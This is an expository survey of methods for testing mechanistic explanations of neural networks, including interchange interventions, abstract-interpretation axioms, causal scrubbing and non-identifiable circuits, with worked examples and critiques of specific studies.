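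Two controls tested whether DAS would succeed with any hypothesis. When the researchers replaced the exclusive "or" in the specification with "and" or "or", the output variable's score fell to between 0.52 and 0.54. When they kept the correct specification but used an untrained transformer, all three variables scored about 0.50. The second control rules out the problem that Geiger and colleagues found in very wide random networks.

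The comparison with probes shows how much a variable's presence in the activations can differ from the network's use of it. Linear probes predicted all three variables with at least 0.97 accuracy, but swapping activations along the probes' directions gave an IIA of only 0.68 to 0.82. Swapping individual neurons gave 0.59 to 0.73. The best direction for reading a variable is therefore not the best direction for controlling it. DAS has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on IIA directly, but it was evaluated on pairs it had not trained on.

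As a further check, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder trained without any information about the specification. For each variable, they found a feature that was active almost exactly when the variable was 1. The cosines between these features' directions and the DAS directions were 0.87, 0.83 and 0.91. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.09 in absolute value, so the agreement is not accidental. The researchers treat it as support for the directions and base their causal claim on the swaps.

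They also followed the variables through training. The 16-bit network had memorised its training examples by about step 1,800 but did not solve new ones until about step 18,600, a delayed form of learning known as grokking. In between, the variables aligned with the specification one after another: the retrieved bit around step 14,500, the carry around step 16,000 and the output around step 17,200. This order matches the dependencies in the program. By contrast, the overall size of the weights had been shrinking gradually since about step 5,000 and did not show which operation was forming.

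### Would any accurate network pass?

The score of 0.97 for the output variable is much weaker evidence than it seems. After the second MLP, the network applies only a linear map to turn the activations into scores for the possible output tokens. Let w be the direction along which the score for "1" rises relative to the score for "0". If we replace the activations' component along w with the source's, the difference between the two scores becomes exactly what it was for the source, so the network outputs the source's bit. The output variable would therefore pass at the last layer of any accurate network with a linear output layer, even one that had memorised a table of answers.

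The controls with "and" and "or" do not fix this problem, because they change the specification's answers as well as its steps. For example, with "and", the specification turns 1011 into 0011 instead of 1100, so a network that correctly adds 1 disagrees with it before anyone intervenes. The same objection applies to another control, in which the researchers tested a network trained to subtract 1 against the specification for adding 1. The carry scored 0.54 and the output scored 0.52.

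A harder test would compare specifications that give the same answers by different steps, as Geiger and colleagues did with equality. For binary increment, one alternative is to find the last 0, change it to 1, copy everything before it and write 0s after it. For 1011, the last 0 is at position 2, and the rule gives 1100. The rule's intermediate variable is the position of the last 0, and no step combines a bit with a carry.

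The carry is therefore the more informative result. It scores 0.96 after the first MLP, whereas copying the output bit would score about 0.5. The second layer seems to use a direction that tracks the carry and combine it with the input bit. This result doesn't show how the first layer computes that direction.

### How the network obtains the carry

The carry depends on every bit to the right of position k, but Lu and colleagues call it a pointwise operation and assign it to an MLP, which works on one position at a time. The B-RASP program gets the carry from an attention operation, so a network that followed the program literally would have computed the carry by the end of the first attention step, where the measured IIA was 0.53.

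The network could instead use attention to average the bits to the right and the MLP to check whether the average is 1, which would fit the score of 0.96 after the MLP. In the simplest version of this account, the average would lie along one direction after the attention step, so swapping that direction would also transfer the carry. The score of 0.53 counts against this version too. The information the first MLP uses to compute the carry apparently reaches it spread over several directions, which a search with r = 1 cannot find.

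After the first position, the network can also often work out the carry from the output bits it has already written. If an earlier output bit differs from its input bit, a carry reached that position, so all the bits to its right are 1 and the current carry is 1. If no earlier bit has changed and the current input bit is 1, there must be a 0 further right, so the carry is 0. The network has to look at the remaining input bits only at the first position and at 0s where no earlier bit has changed.

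A network using this shortcut could store the result along the same carry direction and score just as well. We could distinguish the shortcut from the specification's steps by giving the network a deliberately wrong prefix. Suppose the input is 1011 and we replace the first two output bits, 11, with 10. The specification still requires 0 as the third bit, because the input bit to the right of position 3 is 1, but the shortcut gives 1, because neither written bit differs from the input.

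Another problem for the test is that carries are rare. In a 16-bit number, the carry at position 1 is 1 only if the other fifteen bits are all 1, which is true of two inputs out of 65,536. Every pair with different carries at that position must contain one of those two inputs, so the held-out pairs are hardly new. At position 2 there are four such inputs, and the number doubles with each further position. At the last position the carry never varies, so there are no such pairs.

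### Two scores that do not fit the set-up

Some of the published numbers, such as the IIA of 0.92 for the carry after the second MLP, are hard to reconcile with the experiment as Lu and colleagues describe it. When two inputs differ in both the carry and the input bit, their output bits are equal, say both 1. Under the specification, swapping the carries should change both outputs to 0. But the swap only exchanges parts of the two activations, so their sum stays the same. If the output layer is linear, the sum of their scores for "1" over "0" also stays the same. Both scores were positive before the swap, so they cannot both become negative, and at least one of the outputs will not change to 0. Half of all pairs with different carries are of this kind, so the IIA can be at most 0.75. A normalisation step before the output layer could raise this limit a little, but probably not to 0.92.

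The other is the score of 0.52 for the output bit after the first attention step. The carry is usually 0 except near the right-hand end, so the output bit usually equals the input bit. Averaged over the 16 positions, two random inputs have the same carry about 92% of the time. In those cases, swapping the retrieved bit also produces the source's output bit. The direction that scores 0.98 for the retrieved bit should therefore score about 0.9 for the output bit, and DAS should have found it. A sample with equal numbers of 0 and 1 carries would explain the lower score, but the researchers say they sampled uniformly from the inputs where the target variable differs.

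The two discrepancies mean that someone should repeat the experiment before relying on its exact numbers, though neither shows that the carry result is wrong. Lu and colleagues presented the paper in Lisbon in July 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat it.

### Why the recurrent networks failed

Lu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, a GRU and Mamba, a newer design with a state of fixed size, on the same task. All three networks had about as many parameters as the transformer. They memorised the training examples but did badly on new ones. The LSTM got 71% of unseen 8-bit numbers completely right, 7% of 16-bit numbers and 1% of 24-bit numbers. The researchers attribute the decline to the number of states an automaton needs for n-bit increment, which is at least about 2ⁿ.

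That bound is correct but far too low to explain the results. An automaton must remember the whole input before it starts to write, which takes about 17 million states for 24 bits. The LSTM had 223 hidden units, and even if each could hold only one bit, 24 of them could store the number. The bound explains even less for 8-bit numbers, which need only a few hundred states. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved a gap between transformers and recurrent networks using much larger counters, with 2ⁿ bits instead of n.

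Training is the more likely cause, because all these networks could fit the examples they saw, and doubling their size raised the LSTM's score on 16-bit numbers only from 7% to 10%. The experiment suggests that this training recipe works better for transformers on this task, but it doesn't show that recurrent networks of this size cannot do it.

### Carries in pre-trained language models

A small transformer trained only on binary increment is a favourable case. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for a carry in language models that had learned arithmetic from ordinary text. Their causal model for adding two-digit numbers has a variable that is 1 when the units digits produce a carry. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. If we replace this carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, the answer should become 32.

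The result was much weaker than for binary increment. In Llama-3.1 8B, which answers 96% of the additions correctly, the best layer reached an IIA of 65% with DAS. Gemma-2 2B was at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the two models may differ because of how they tokenize numbers, since only Llama treats a multi-digit number as one token. They also consider that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a form that no linear subspace can isolate. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, because a low IIA after a limited search is evidence against only one kind of representation at the places searched.

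Results were clearer for multiple-choice questions, where the causal model finds the position of the correct option and then outputs its label. To separate these two variables, the researchers changed both the labels and the order of the options. Suppose the base question has options A to D, and the source question has options W to Z with the correct answer first. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer A, while swapping in its output label should make the model answer W. On simple questions about object colours, the position variable reached 91% in Llama, 93% in Gemma and 100% in the much smaller Qwen-2.5 0.5B, each at its best layer. On school science questions, it reached 84% in Llama and 88% in Gemma.

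These tests also support the objection to the output variable in the increment experiment. On the colour questions, replacing the entire activation at the best layer scored 99–100% for the output label in all three models, with no search for directions. The same replacement scored only 68% for the position variable in Llama and 77% in Gemma, because it transfers the label along with the position.

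The benchmark then became a public competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team substantially improved on the original scores for locating causal variables by using low-dimensional and non-linear maps instead of a plain rotation. Such maps can find variables that lie along curves, and may find a carry where DAS did not. They also make a successful match less informative, because a map between a network and an algorithm can be so entangled that it gives little insight into the network's behaviour (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025).

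## What must hold for an account of a network to count as correct?

Interchange interventions test whether one variable of a specification has a counterpart in a network. A claim to have explained a whole network, from input to output, requires a criterion for the entire chain of steps. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts four conditions from Ayonrinde and Jaburi. An explanation is valid if it concerns the network and not the system around it, refers to real entities inside the network, traces a step-by-step causal chain, and makes testable predictions. These conditions determine which statements are candidate explanations, but a candidate can still be false. For example, "The first attention step computes the carry" meets all four conditions, but the experiment on binary increment gave evidence against it.

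In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (2024), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues object that researchers have judged accounts of networks by ad hoc standards. They propose axioms for judging an account by how often it agrees with the network, at every step as well as at the output.

### Translating between activations and symbols

The axioms draw on abstract interpretation, a method for analysing programs that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. An analyser replaces exact values with simpler descriptions and runs the program on those descriptions. One that tracks only signs can determine that a negative number times a positive one is negative without using their exact values. An abstraction function α turns a value into its description, so −3 becomes "negative", and a concretization function γ turns a description into the values it covers.

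In Palumbo and colleagues' version, the values are a network's activations, and the descriptions are the symbols in a researcher's account, such as a list of clauses. The function α maps activations to symbols, much as a probe does, and γ maps symbols back to activations. The original theory, from program analysis, requires the description to cover the true value on every run, but Palumbo and colleagues only require the account to agree with the network on most inputs.

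A small example shows why both functions are useful. Suppose a network takes two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, computes v = 0.9a + 1.1b, and outputs 1 if v is above 1.5 and 0 otherwise. Our account is "count the 1s, then check whether there are two". Let α round v to the nearest whole number to get a count, and let γ turn a count into the value of v equal to it. For the input (1, 0), v is 0.9 and α gives 1, which is the correct count. If we replace 0.9 with γ(1) = 1, the output is still 0. Both checks also succeed for the other three inputs.

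If we lower the threshold from 1.5 to 1.05, the network outputs 1 for (0, 1), where v is 1.1, and 0 for (1, 0), where v is 0.9, so its output now equals b. α still maps v to the correct count on every input. But replacing 1.1 with γ(1) = 1 changes the output from 1 to 0, because the network relies on the difference between 0.9 and 1.1, which the count leaves out.

### The four axioms

The researcher first divides the network t into n steps t₁, …, tₙ, often its layers, and the account h into the same number of steps h₁, …, hₙ. Let x₀ be the input and xᵢ the network's activations after step i. Let s₀ = α₀(x₀) be the input in symbols and sᵢ = hᵢ(sᵢ₋₁) the account's own symbols after step i. Finally, let restᵢ(v) be the output when the network's remaining steps run on activations v. For each step i, the following equations must hold with probability at least 1 − ε when the inputs come from a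 chosen distribution D:

| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(xᵢ) = sᵢ |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(xᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(xᵢ₋₁)) |
| Prefix replaceability | restᵢ(γᵢ(sᵢ)) = t(x₀) |
| Component replaceability | restᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(xᵢ₋₁)))) = t(x₀) |

Prefix equivalence compares the results of the network and the account after both run for i steps from the same input. Component equivalence tests step i alone by giving the account's version of that step the symbols read from the network's activations. The replaceability axioms write the account's result into the network, run the remaining steps and compare the output with the original. In the example with the lowered threshold, both equivalence axioms hold at the first step, but replaceability fails there on one input in four.

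An account is ε-accurate if all four axioms hold at every step with the same ε, so its worst score determines its accuracy. Palumbo and colleagues believe these axioms are necessary but perhaps not sufficient. A copy of the network would satisfy them with ε = 0 if α and γ left their inputs unchanged, but it wouldn't explain the network. The axioms also don't cover whether a person can follow the account, which Palumbo and colleagues consider subjective and leave to the field of application.

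### Why checking each step is not enough

Suppose that every step of an account passes the component test with an error rate of at most ε. On an input where no step errs in this test, the account's symbols after step 1 match the network's, so step 2 starts from the same symbols as in the test and again gives the right result, and so on through the last step. The full chain can therefore fail only on inputs where at least one step errs, and with n steps these make up at most nε of all inputs. With 20 steps and an ε of 5%, this limit is 100%, so the component tests give no guarantee about the accuracy of the full chain.

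The worst case occurs when the steps err on different inputs and no later step repairs the damage. All 20 steps would be right on about 36% of inputs (0.95²⁰) if their errors were independent, and on 95% if they all erred on the same inputs. Component tests give the same scores in all three cases, so prefix equivalence has to be measured separately.

Conversely, if the account matches the network after step i − 1 and after step i, then step i on its own must also match. Prefix equivalence with error rate ε therefore implies component equivalence with an error rate of at most 2ε.

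### A network that solves 2-SAT

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a transformer trained on 2-SAT. This problem is like the 3-SAT problems that Pan and colleagues' constructed transformer solves, except that each clause joins exactly two literals (variables or their negations). For example, the formula (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂) is satisfiable because both clauses are true when x₀ is true and the other variables are false.

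The researchers generated random formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, and used the solver Z3 to label each one satisfiable or unsatisfiable. They kept a million of each and trained a two-layer network on 60% of them. The network reads a formula as 41 tokens, four for each clause and a colon at the end, and predicts "s" or "u" as the next token. It was right on 99.76% of the test formulas.

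Attention patterns explained most of what the first layer does. At the second literal of each clause, the attention head attends mainly to that literal and the one before it. In the second layer, the colon token attends mainly to these second-literal positions. The researchers concluded that the first layer parses the formula and stores each clause at the position of its second literal. They concluded this without analysing the first layer's MLP, so the account describes what the layer produces but not how every part of it works.

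The second layer was harder to interpret, because its attention patterns did not reveal a rule. Its MLP has 512 hidden neurons, but only 34 noticeably affect the answer, and all 34 push it towards "satisfiable". Five variables have only 32 possible assignments of true and false, and a neuron's average activation depended strongly on which assignments satisfied the formula. The network had apparently learned to try the assignments by brute force, although 2-SAT has fast algorithms.

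The simplest description of such a neuron is an "or", meaning that it becomes active if at least one assignment from its own list satisfies the formula. Some neurons did not fit this description because they became less active when certain assignments satisfied the formula. The researchers therefore also trained a decision tree for each neuron. A decision tree checks a series of yes-or-no conditions, here whether a given assignment satisfies the formula, and then predicts whether the neuron's activation is above 0.5.

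In the complete account, the network parses the formula into clauses, uses the 34 neurons to evaluate combinations of assignments, and answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

### How well the account fits

To test the parsing step, the researchers computed a typical activation for each possible clause. They let the first layer attend only to the clause's two literals and averaged the result over the ten positions a clause can occupy. α compares the activation at each clause's second literal with these typical ones and picks the most similar clause. γ writes the typical activation at those positions and the dataset average everywhere else. A parsed formula contains the same information as an unparsed one, so an α that could use activations from any position might recover the clauses even if the layer had not grouped the literals. This α identifies both of a clause's literals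 from the activation at a single position, which is evidence that the layer did group them.

For the neurons, α records which of the 34 have an activation above 0.5. γ sets each neuron that should be active to 2 and the other neurons to zero. The error rates were as follows:

| Step of the account | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
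| Parse the clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evaluate, with decision trees | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Evaluate, with "or" only | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Answer, after decision trees | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Answer, after "or" only | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

By the definition above, the account with decision trees is 0.182-accurate and the simpler one is 0.309-accurate. The 18.2% error rate is less serious than it looks, because a formula counts as an error if even one of the 34 neurons differs from the account's prediction. If errors were independent across neurons, a rate of about 0.6% per neuron would produce the 18.2%.

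The two descriptions of the neurons show why output tests are not enough. The "or" account predicts the neurons much worse than the decision trees do, but it agrees with the network's final answer more often. That agreement is weak evidence of mechanism. The network is wrong on about 0.24% of formulas, so any correct 2-SAT solver would disagree with it about that often, whatever method the solver used. The "or" account disagrees with the network on 0.3% of formulas, which is only slightly more.

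The replaceability scores also depend on how γ turns symbols into activations. It writes an active neuron as 2, which is four times the threshold at which α counts a neuron as active. When the researchers removed this amplification, replacing the neurons changed the answer on 24.9% of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5% with the "or" account. The low scores in the table were therefore measured with a stronger signal than the symbols alone justify. The amplification may also be why replacing the first layer alone disturbs the output more than replacing everything up to the neurons.

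The analyst also has to decide what counts as equal. The parsing score treats "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause. If the order has to match, the error rate rises from 0.004% to 84.9%. Ignoring the order is reasonable because it does not affect satisfiability and barely affects the second layer's behaviour, but a reader who did not know about this choice would learn little from the score.

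### Samples are not proofs

All these numbers are estimates from samples. Palumbo and colleagues generated a separate set of 200,000 formulas for the analysis and held out 80,000 of them for testing. Each reported ε is the upper end of a one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval. For parsing, they found no errors in the 80,000 formulas. They report an ε of 0.00374% because, if the true error rate were higher, a sample of this size would contain no errors less than 5% of the time.

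Nobody has proved that the axioms hold for this network on every formula. With ten clauses of two literals each, and ten possible literals from five variables, there are up to 10²⁰ formulas. If all were equally likely, an error rate at the 0.00374% bound would still allow the parsing account to fail on nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ of them. The bound also applies only to formulas from the same random generator, so a deliberate search could find failures far more often. A guarantee for every input requires a proof that uses the mechanism as a premise.

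### Modular addition as a test case

The axioms can also reveal gaps in an existing analysis. Nanda and colleagues' study of modular addition, which found the Fourier method mentioned earlier, is a well-known attempt to explain a small network completely. The network represents each input by cosines and sines at a few frequencies, combines them to get the cosine and sine of the sum, then scores every possible answer c.

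On a twelve-hour dial, where each hour is 30°, one such score is cos(30° × (a + b − c)). For 9 + 5, this is cos(30° × (14 − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at c = 2, because 14 and 2 differ by a full turn. These formulas work without a separate check for whether the sum has passed 12.

Nanda and colleagues offered four kinds of evidence for their account. Palumbo and colleagues compare three of them to component equivalence, because these three match individual parts of the network with parts of the account. The fourth resembles component replaceability, because it involves replacing parts of the network with the corresponding formulas and checking the output. None of the four involves running several steps of the account in a row from the inputs and comparing the result with the network's, as the prefix axioms require. The original evidence therefore doesn't show whether small errors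 build up from step to step.

For this network, the gap is probably small. The account has about three steps, so the chain can fail at most about three times as often as its worst step. The network adds modulo 113, so there are only 113², or 12,769, possible pairs of inputs. Researchers could check every axiom on all of them and get exact error rates instead of estimates.

Requiring exact equality is a bigger difficulty. In the 2-SAT account the symbols are clauses and truth values, which either match or don't. In modular addition they are cosines and sines, and two real numbers almost never agree to the last digit. Rounding them in α makes exact matches possible, but two nearly identical numbers can still round to different values. If an account has ten such numbers and each independently has a 10% chance of rounding differently, all ten will match on only about 35% of inputs, even if none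 of the differences affects the answer. For continuous quantities, a high ε may therefore be due more to the rounding rule than to errors in the account.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed another general test, which needs neither α nor γ. A hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a list of which nodes correspond. The hypothesis implies that some activations are interchangeable, without specifying how they encode a value, and the test exchanges them.

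Suppose a network reads three numbers and decides whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, and the third number is irrelevant. If this is correct, then on the input (5, 6, 7) we should be able to replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4) without changing the network's decision, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. We should also be able to replace the activation of any node that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with its activation on a random input.

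The algorithm works backwards from the output. At each node that matters, it picks a random input that gives the same value in the interpretation, then repeats the process for the nodes that feed into it. A single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network's average loss (its error on the task) should stay the same. Redwood Research reports the result as the share of performance recovered, where 100% means the original loss and 0% means the loss with shuffled labels.

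Familiar explanations did worse than expected. The simple explanation of the two-head circuit for completing repeated sequences recovered only 35% of the performance on text where the circuit is likely to help. An expanded explanation, which let the later head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and added several other routes for information, recovered 86%. For a network that checks whether brackets are balanced, the most detailed hypothesis recovered 72%.

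One of the developers of causal scrubbing later wrote that the method mainly contributed negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research within months. He believes nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size, and he would judge interpretability techniques by their usefulness on practical tasks instead. The explanation of how a network performs modular addition has fared better. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* lists it among the analyses the method can express, and a researcher who ran his own version of the test reported in the discussion that the explanation held up quite well.

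Like the prefix axioms, causal scrubbing lets errors accumulate over several steps, but it measures only the average loss at the end. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on artificial computations whose true structure is known. One computation added four digits in a fixed order, and hypotheses with the wrong order got a worse loss, as they should. But the method could accept a false hypothesis if the replacements improved the result on some inputs and worsened it on others.

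For example, suppose the correct answer is a random bit and a network always outputs a second, unrelated random bit, so it is right half the time. A false hypothesis claims that the network outputs a third random bit. Scrubbing keeps the third bit fixed and draws the second at random, so the network is still right half the time and the false hypothesis recovers all of the performance. The axioms would reject this hypothesis with an ε of about 0.5, because they compare the account with the network on each input and count any changed output as a mismatch, whether it is better or worse.

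Commenters on the post suggested similar repairs, such as comparing outputs input by input or scoring the worst permitted replacement. A defender of causal scrubbing replied that researchers sometimes want to explain the average. If a network contains random interference that doesn't affect its average performance, a good explanation may leave the interference out, and comparing outputs on each input would penalise the explanation for that omission.

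Neither method checks how a single step is computed. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of testing whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁. For positive numbers, this is the same as testing whether x₀ is greater than x₁, so a hypothesis that leaves out the two divisions and represents the whole computation as one node passes perfectly. The axioms would also accept this hypothesis if the analyst treated the whole computation as one step. Dividing the computation into smaller steps would reveal the difference.

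### What interchange interventions test instead

The causal-abstraction experiments in the previous section scored a swap by the network's output. IIA therefore doesn't directly compare the activations with the value that the variable should have. The equivalence axioms require this comparison at every step, and in the 2-SAT study it was the only test that favoured the decision trees.

Defenders of causal abstraction can make two replies to this criticism. First, the equivalence axioms have the same weakness as probes, because α can read a value that the network doesn't use. A swap tests directly whether the network uses the value. Second, the full definition of causal abstraction also covers internal states, and IIA measures only the part about the output.

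Interchange interventions can also detect an error that all four axioms miss. When γ writes symbols into the network, they describe the input the network is already processing, apart from any mistakes in the account, so the axioms don't test what would happen if one variable changed and the others stayed the same. Suppose a network stores two bits that are equal on every test input, and the account is wrong about which one the next step uses. Every equation in the axioms still holds, because the two bits always agree. An interchange intervention can copy just one of them from an input where both have the opposite value, and the output will change only if the network uses that bit.

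## Can different accounts of the same network pass the same tests?

They can, and the exclusive "or" of two bits, XOR, is a small enough task to show how. Here are two formulas for it:

- P: (a or b) and not (a and b)
- Q: (a and not b) or (b and not a)

| a | b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
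| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P's two intermediate values are the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and Q's are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1). To tell the formulas apart, we have to swap an intermediate value that only one of them uses. Under P, copying "a or b" from (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) should change the output to 1, although both inputs give 0 on their own. Under Q, copying "a and not b" from (0, 1) into a run on (1, 0) should change the output to 0, although both inputs give 1 on their own.

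For some networks, only one of the two accounts matches. Suppose a "counting network" computes h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), and outputs 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ is above 0.5. If h₁ stands for "a or b" and h₂ for "a and b", every swap has the effect that P predicts. Q cannot match this layer, because h₁ has the same value for (0, 1) as for (1, 0), and so does h₂. A network that computes g₁ = ReLU(a − b) and g₂ = ReLU(b − a), and outputs 1 if their sum is above 0.5, matches Q but cannot match P.

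### How many accounts pass in a trained network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) took networks small enough to search exhaustively and looked for every explanation that passes the usual tests. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Two explanations of the same behaviour conflict if they give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

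Their first example is a network trained on XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It has 18 connections, so a computer can try all 262,144 subsets of them. The researchers searched in two ways:

- Starting from the circuit, they deleted everything outside a candidate circuit and kept the candidate if it still computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each neuron with a logic gate, choosing a cut-off between the activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 consistent labellings each.
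- Starting from the algorithm, they took two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values with an IIA of 1. Both formulas passed, in a total of 159 different placements.

These totals overstate the disagreement. For a second XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings of one circuit, which use only six different sets of cut-offs. Each set allows four ways of naming the gates, which differ only for combinations of values that no network input produces. In one labelling, for example, a neuron computes the "or" of its two inputs, and in another it copies the first. The two labels give different outputs only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1. This never happens in an ordinary run, because the first input is "not (a and b)" and the second is "not (a or b)". An interchange intervention could create this combination and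 settle which gate the neuron computes.

The choice of cut-off creates a more serious ambiguity. In the counting network, h₁ is 0, 1 or 2. If we treat values above 0.5 as true, h₁ represents "a or b", but if we move the cut-off to 1.5, it represents "a and b". The first-layer neurons in the trained circuit allow the same two readings.

The search from the algorithm gives a similar result. For the second network, the researchers tested all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth, and four passed. De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (x or y)" into "(not x) and (not y)", reduce these four to two. One is P, and the other is P with a redundant check that a or b is true. None of them uses Q's intermediate values, so the causal test excluded Q in this network. But it did not determine where P is located, because either of two first-layer neurons could hold "a or b".

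As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of accounts, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity. Training to a lower error did not eliminate the multiple accounts. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

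Nobody can count the accounts for a language model in this way. A network with two hidden layers of five neurons already has 40 connections and about a trillion subsets of them, and Méloux and colleagues had to leave out the denser circuits. They also cite results by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) on the computational complexity of circuit discovery as a sign that questions about a network's internals are intrinsically hard to compute. The size of the search space alone doesn't prove this, since a clever algorithm might avoid most of it. Since they can't check every circuit, researchers use heuristics that return one, without showing how many others would have passed. Published papers still tend to call the result "the circuit" for a task.

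### Maps that can match anything

In these searches, each intermediate value had to correspond to particular neurons. DAS also allows directions, and some later methods allow curved, non-linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* contains a proof that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network with an IIA of 1. The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite texts can;
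- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

XOR shows why this works. Suppose a layer holds a and b unchanged and the counting network follows it. The network never computes Q's values, "a and not b" and "b and not a", but we can still find them in this layer with a reversible map. The map leaves the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) as they are, because they already match Q's values. For both (0, 0) and (1, 1), Q's values are 0, 0. A reversible map can't send both to the same point, so it sends (0, 0) to (0, 0) and (1, 1) to (0.1, 0), and we count 0.1 as 0.

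Swaps can now produce the values 1, 1, which no input gives. Q requires an output of 1 for these values, so we translate them back into any unused activations for which the network outputs 1, such as (0.9, 0). We treat the remaining combination, 0.1 and 1, in the same way. Every swap then has the effect that Q predicts, and another map would do the same for P. We can build such a map only if we know what Q requires and what the network does with any activations we give it, so the match reflects that knowledge rather than anything the network computes.

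A rotation cannot do this here, because no single direction in the plane of a and b passes all the swaps for "a and not b". DAS with one direction would therefore reject Q. The theorem also doesn't apply to h₁ and h₂, because it assumes that different inputs stay distinct, and h₁ and h₂ merge (0, 1) with (1, 0). Transformers with random weights almost surely meet this assumption if we ignore rounding.

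The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but the researchers also learned one by gradient descent. They returned to the task of deciding whether two pairs are both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, the IIA for the two equalities fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are in earlier layers. A flexible map, itself a reversible neural network, scored nearly perfectly in every layer, so its scores didn't indicate where the variables are. On a network with random weights, the most flexible map still reached an IIA of more than 80%.

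They also tested language models from the Pythia family on indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names recur, then uses that order to choose a name. Of the four model sizes tested, only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. The flexible map still matched the algorithm to all four, and the match was perfect when the models had random weights. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. If the same map fits a network that cannot do the task, a perfect IIA is no evidence that a trained network follows the algorithm.

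Flexible maps do not always succeed in practice. On the equality task, a model whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object stayed at about 50% with every map tested. The researchers suspect their map was too small, because further tests suggested that the network does store the object's identity.

### Misleading directions

Even a map restricted to a single direction can produce false matches. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already shown that a swap along one direction can have the right effect through a route the network doesn't normally use.

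Their smallest example has three hidden units. The network copies its input x to units 1 and 3 and sets unit 2 to zero. It then outputs unit 3 plus twice unit 2, which equals x. The input reaches the output through unit 3. Unit 1 also varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). If we swap along the direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally, we spread the difference of 4 in unit 1 over both units and get (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped unit 3, because the information from unit 1 now affects the output through unit 2.

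Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. Earlier work had traced a signal about the order of the names to certain attention heads and found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Using DAS, the researchers still found a direction in that MLP's activations. Swapping activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name (the difference between the two names' scores) by 47% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 14%. Replacing all of the MLP's activations at that position made the preference slightly stronger. Swapping along a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 141%, enough to reverse it, and by 128% after a similar removal.

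Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that this removal test would also reject unit 3 in the small example. Without the part of unit 3's direction that cannot affect the output, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5. However, they got 1.8 by using the remaining part of the direction at its original length, which is less than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the usual formula for a swap requires, the output is 5 again.

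The test cannot identify the genuine direction in this small network, with or without rescaling. The misleading direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and without it gives 2.6, which is closer to the correct answer than unit 3's 1.8. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between genuine and misleading directions artificial in this network, because rotating the layer's coordinates makes the misleading direction play the role of unit 3. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the network.

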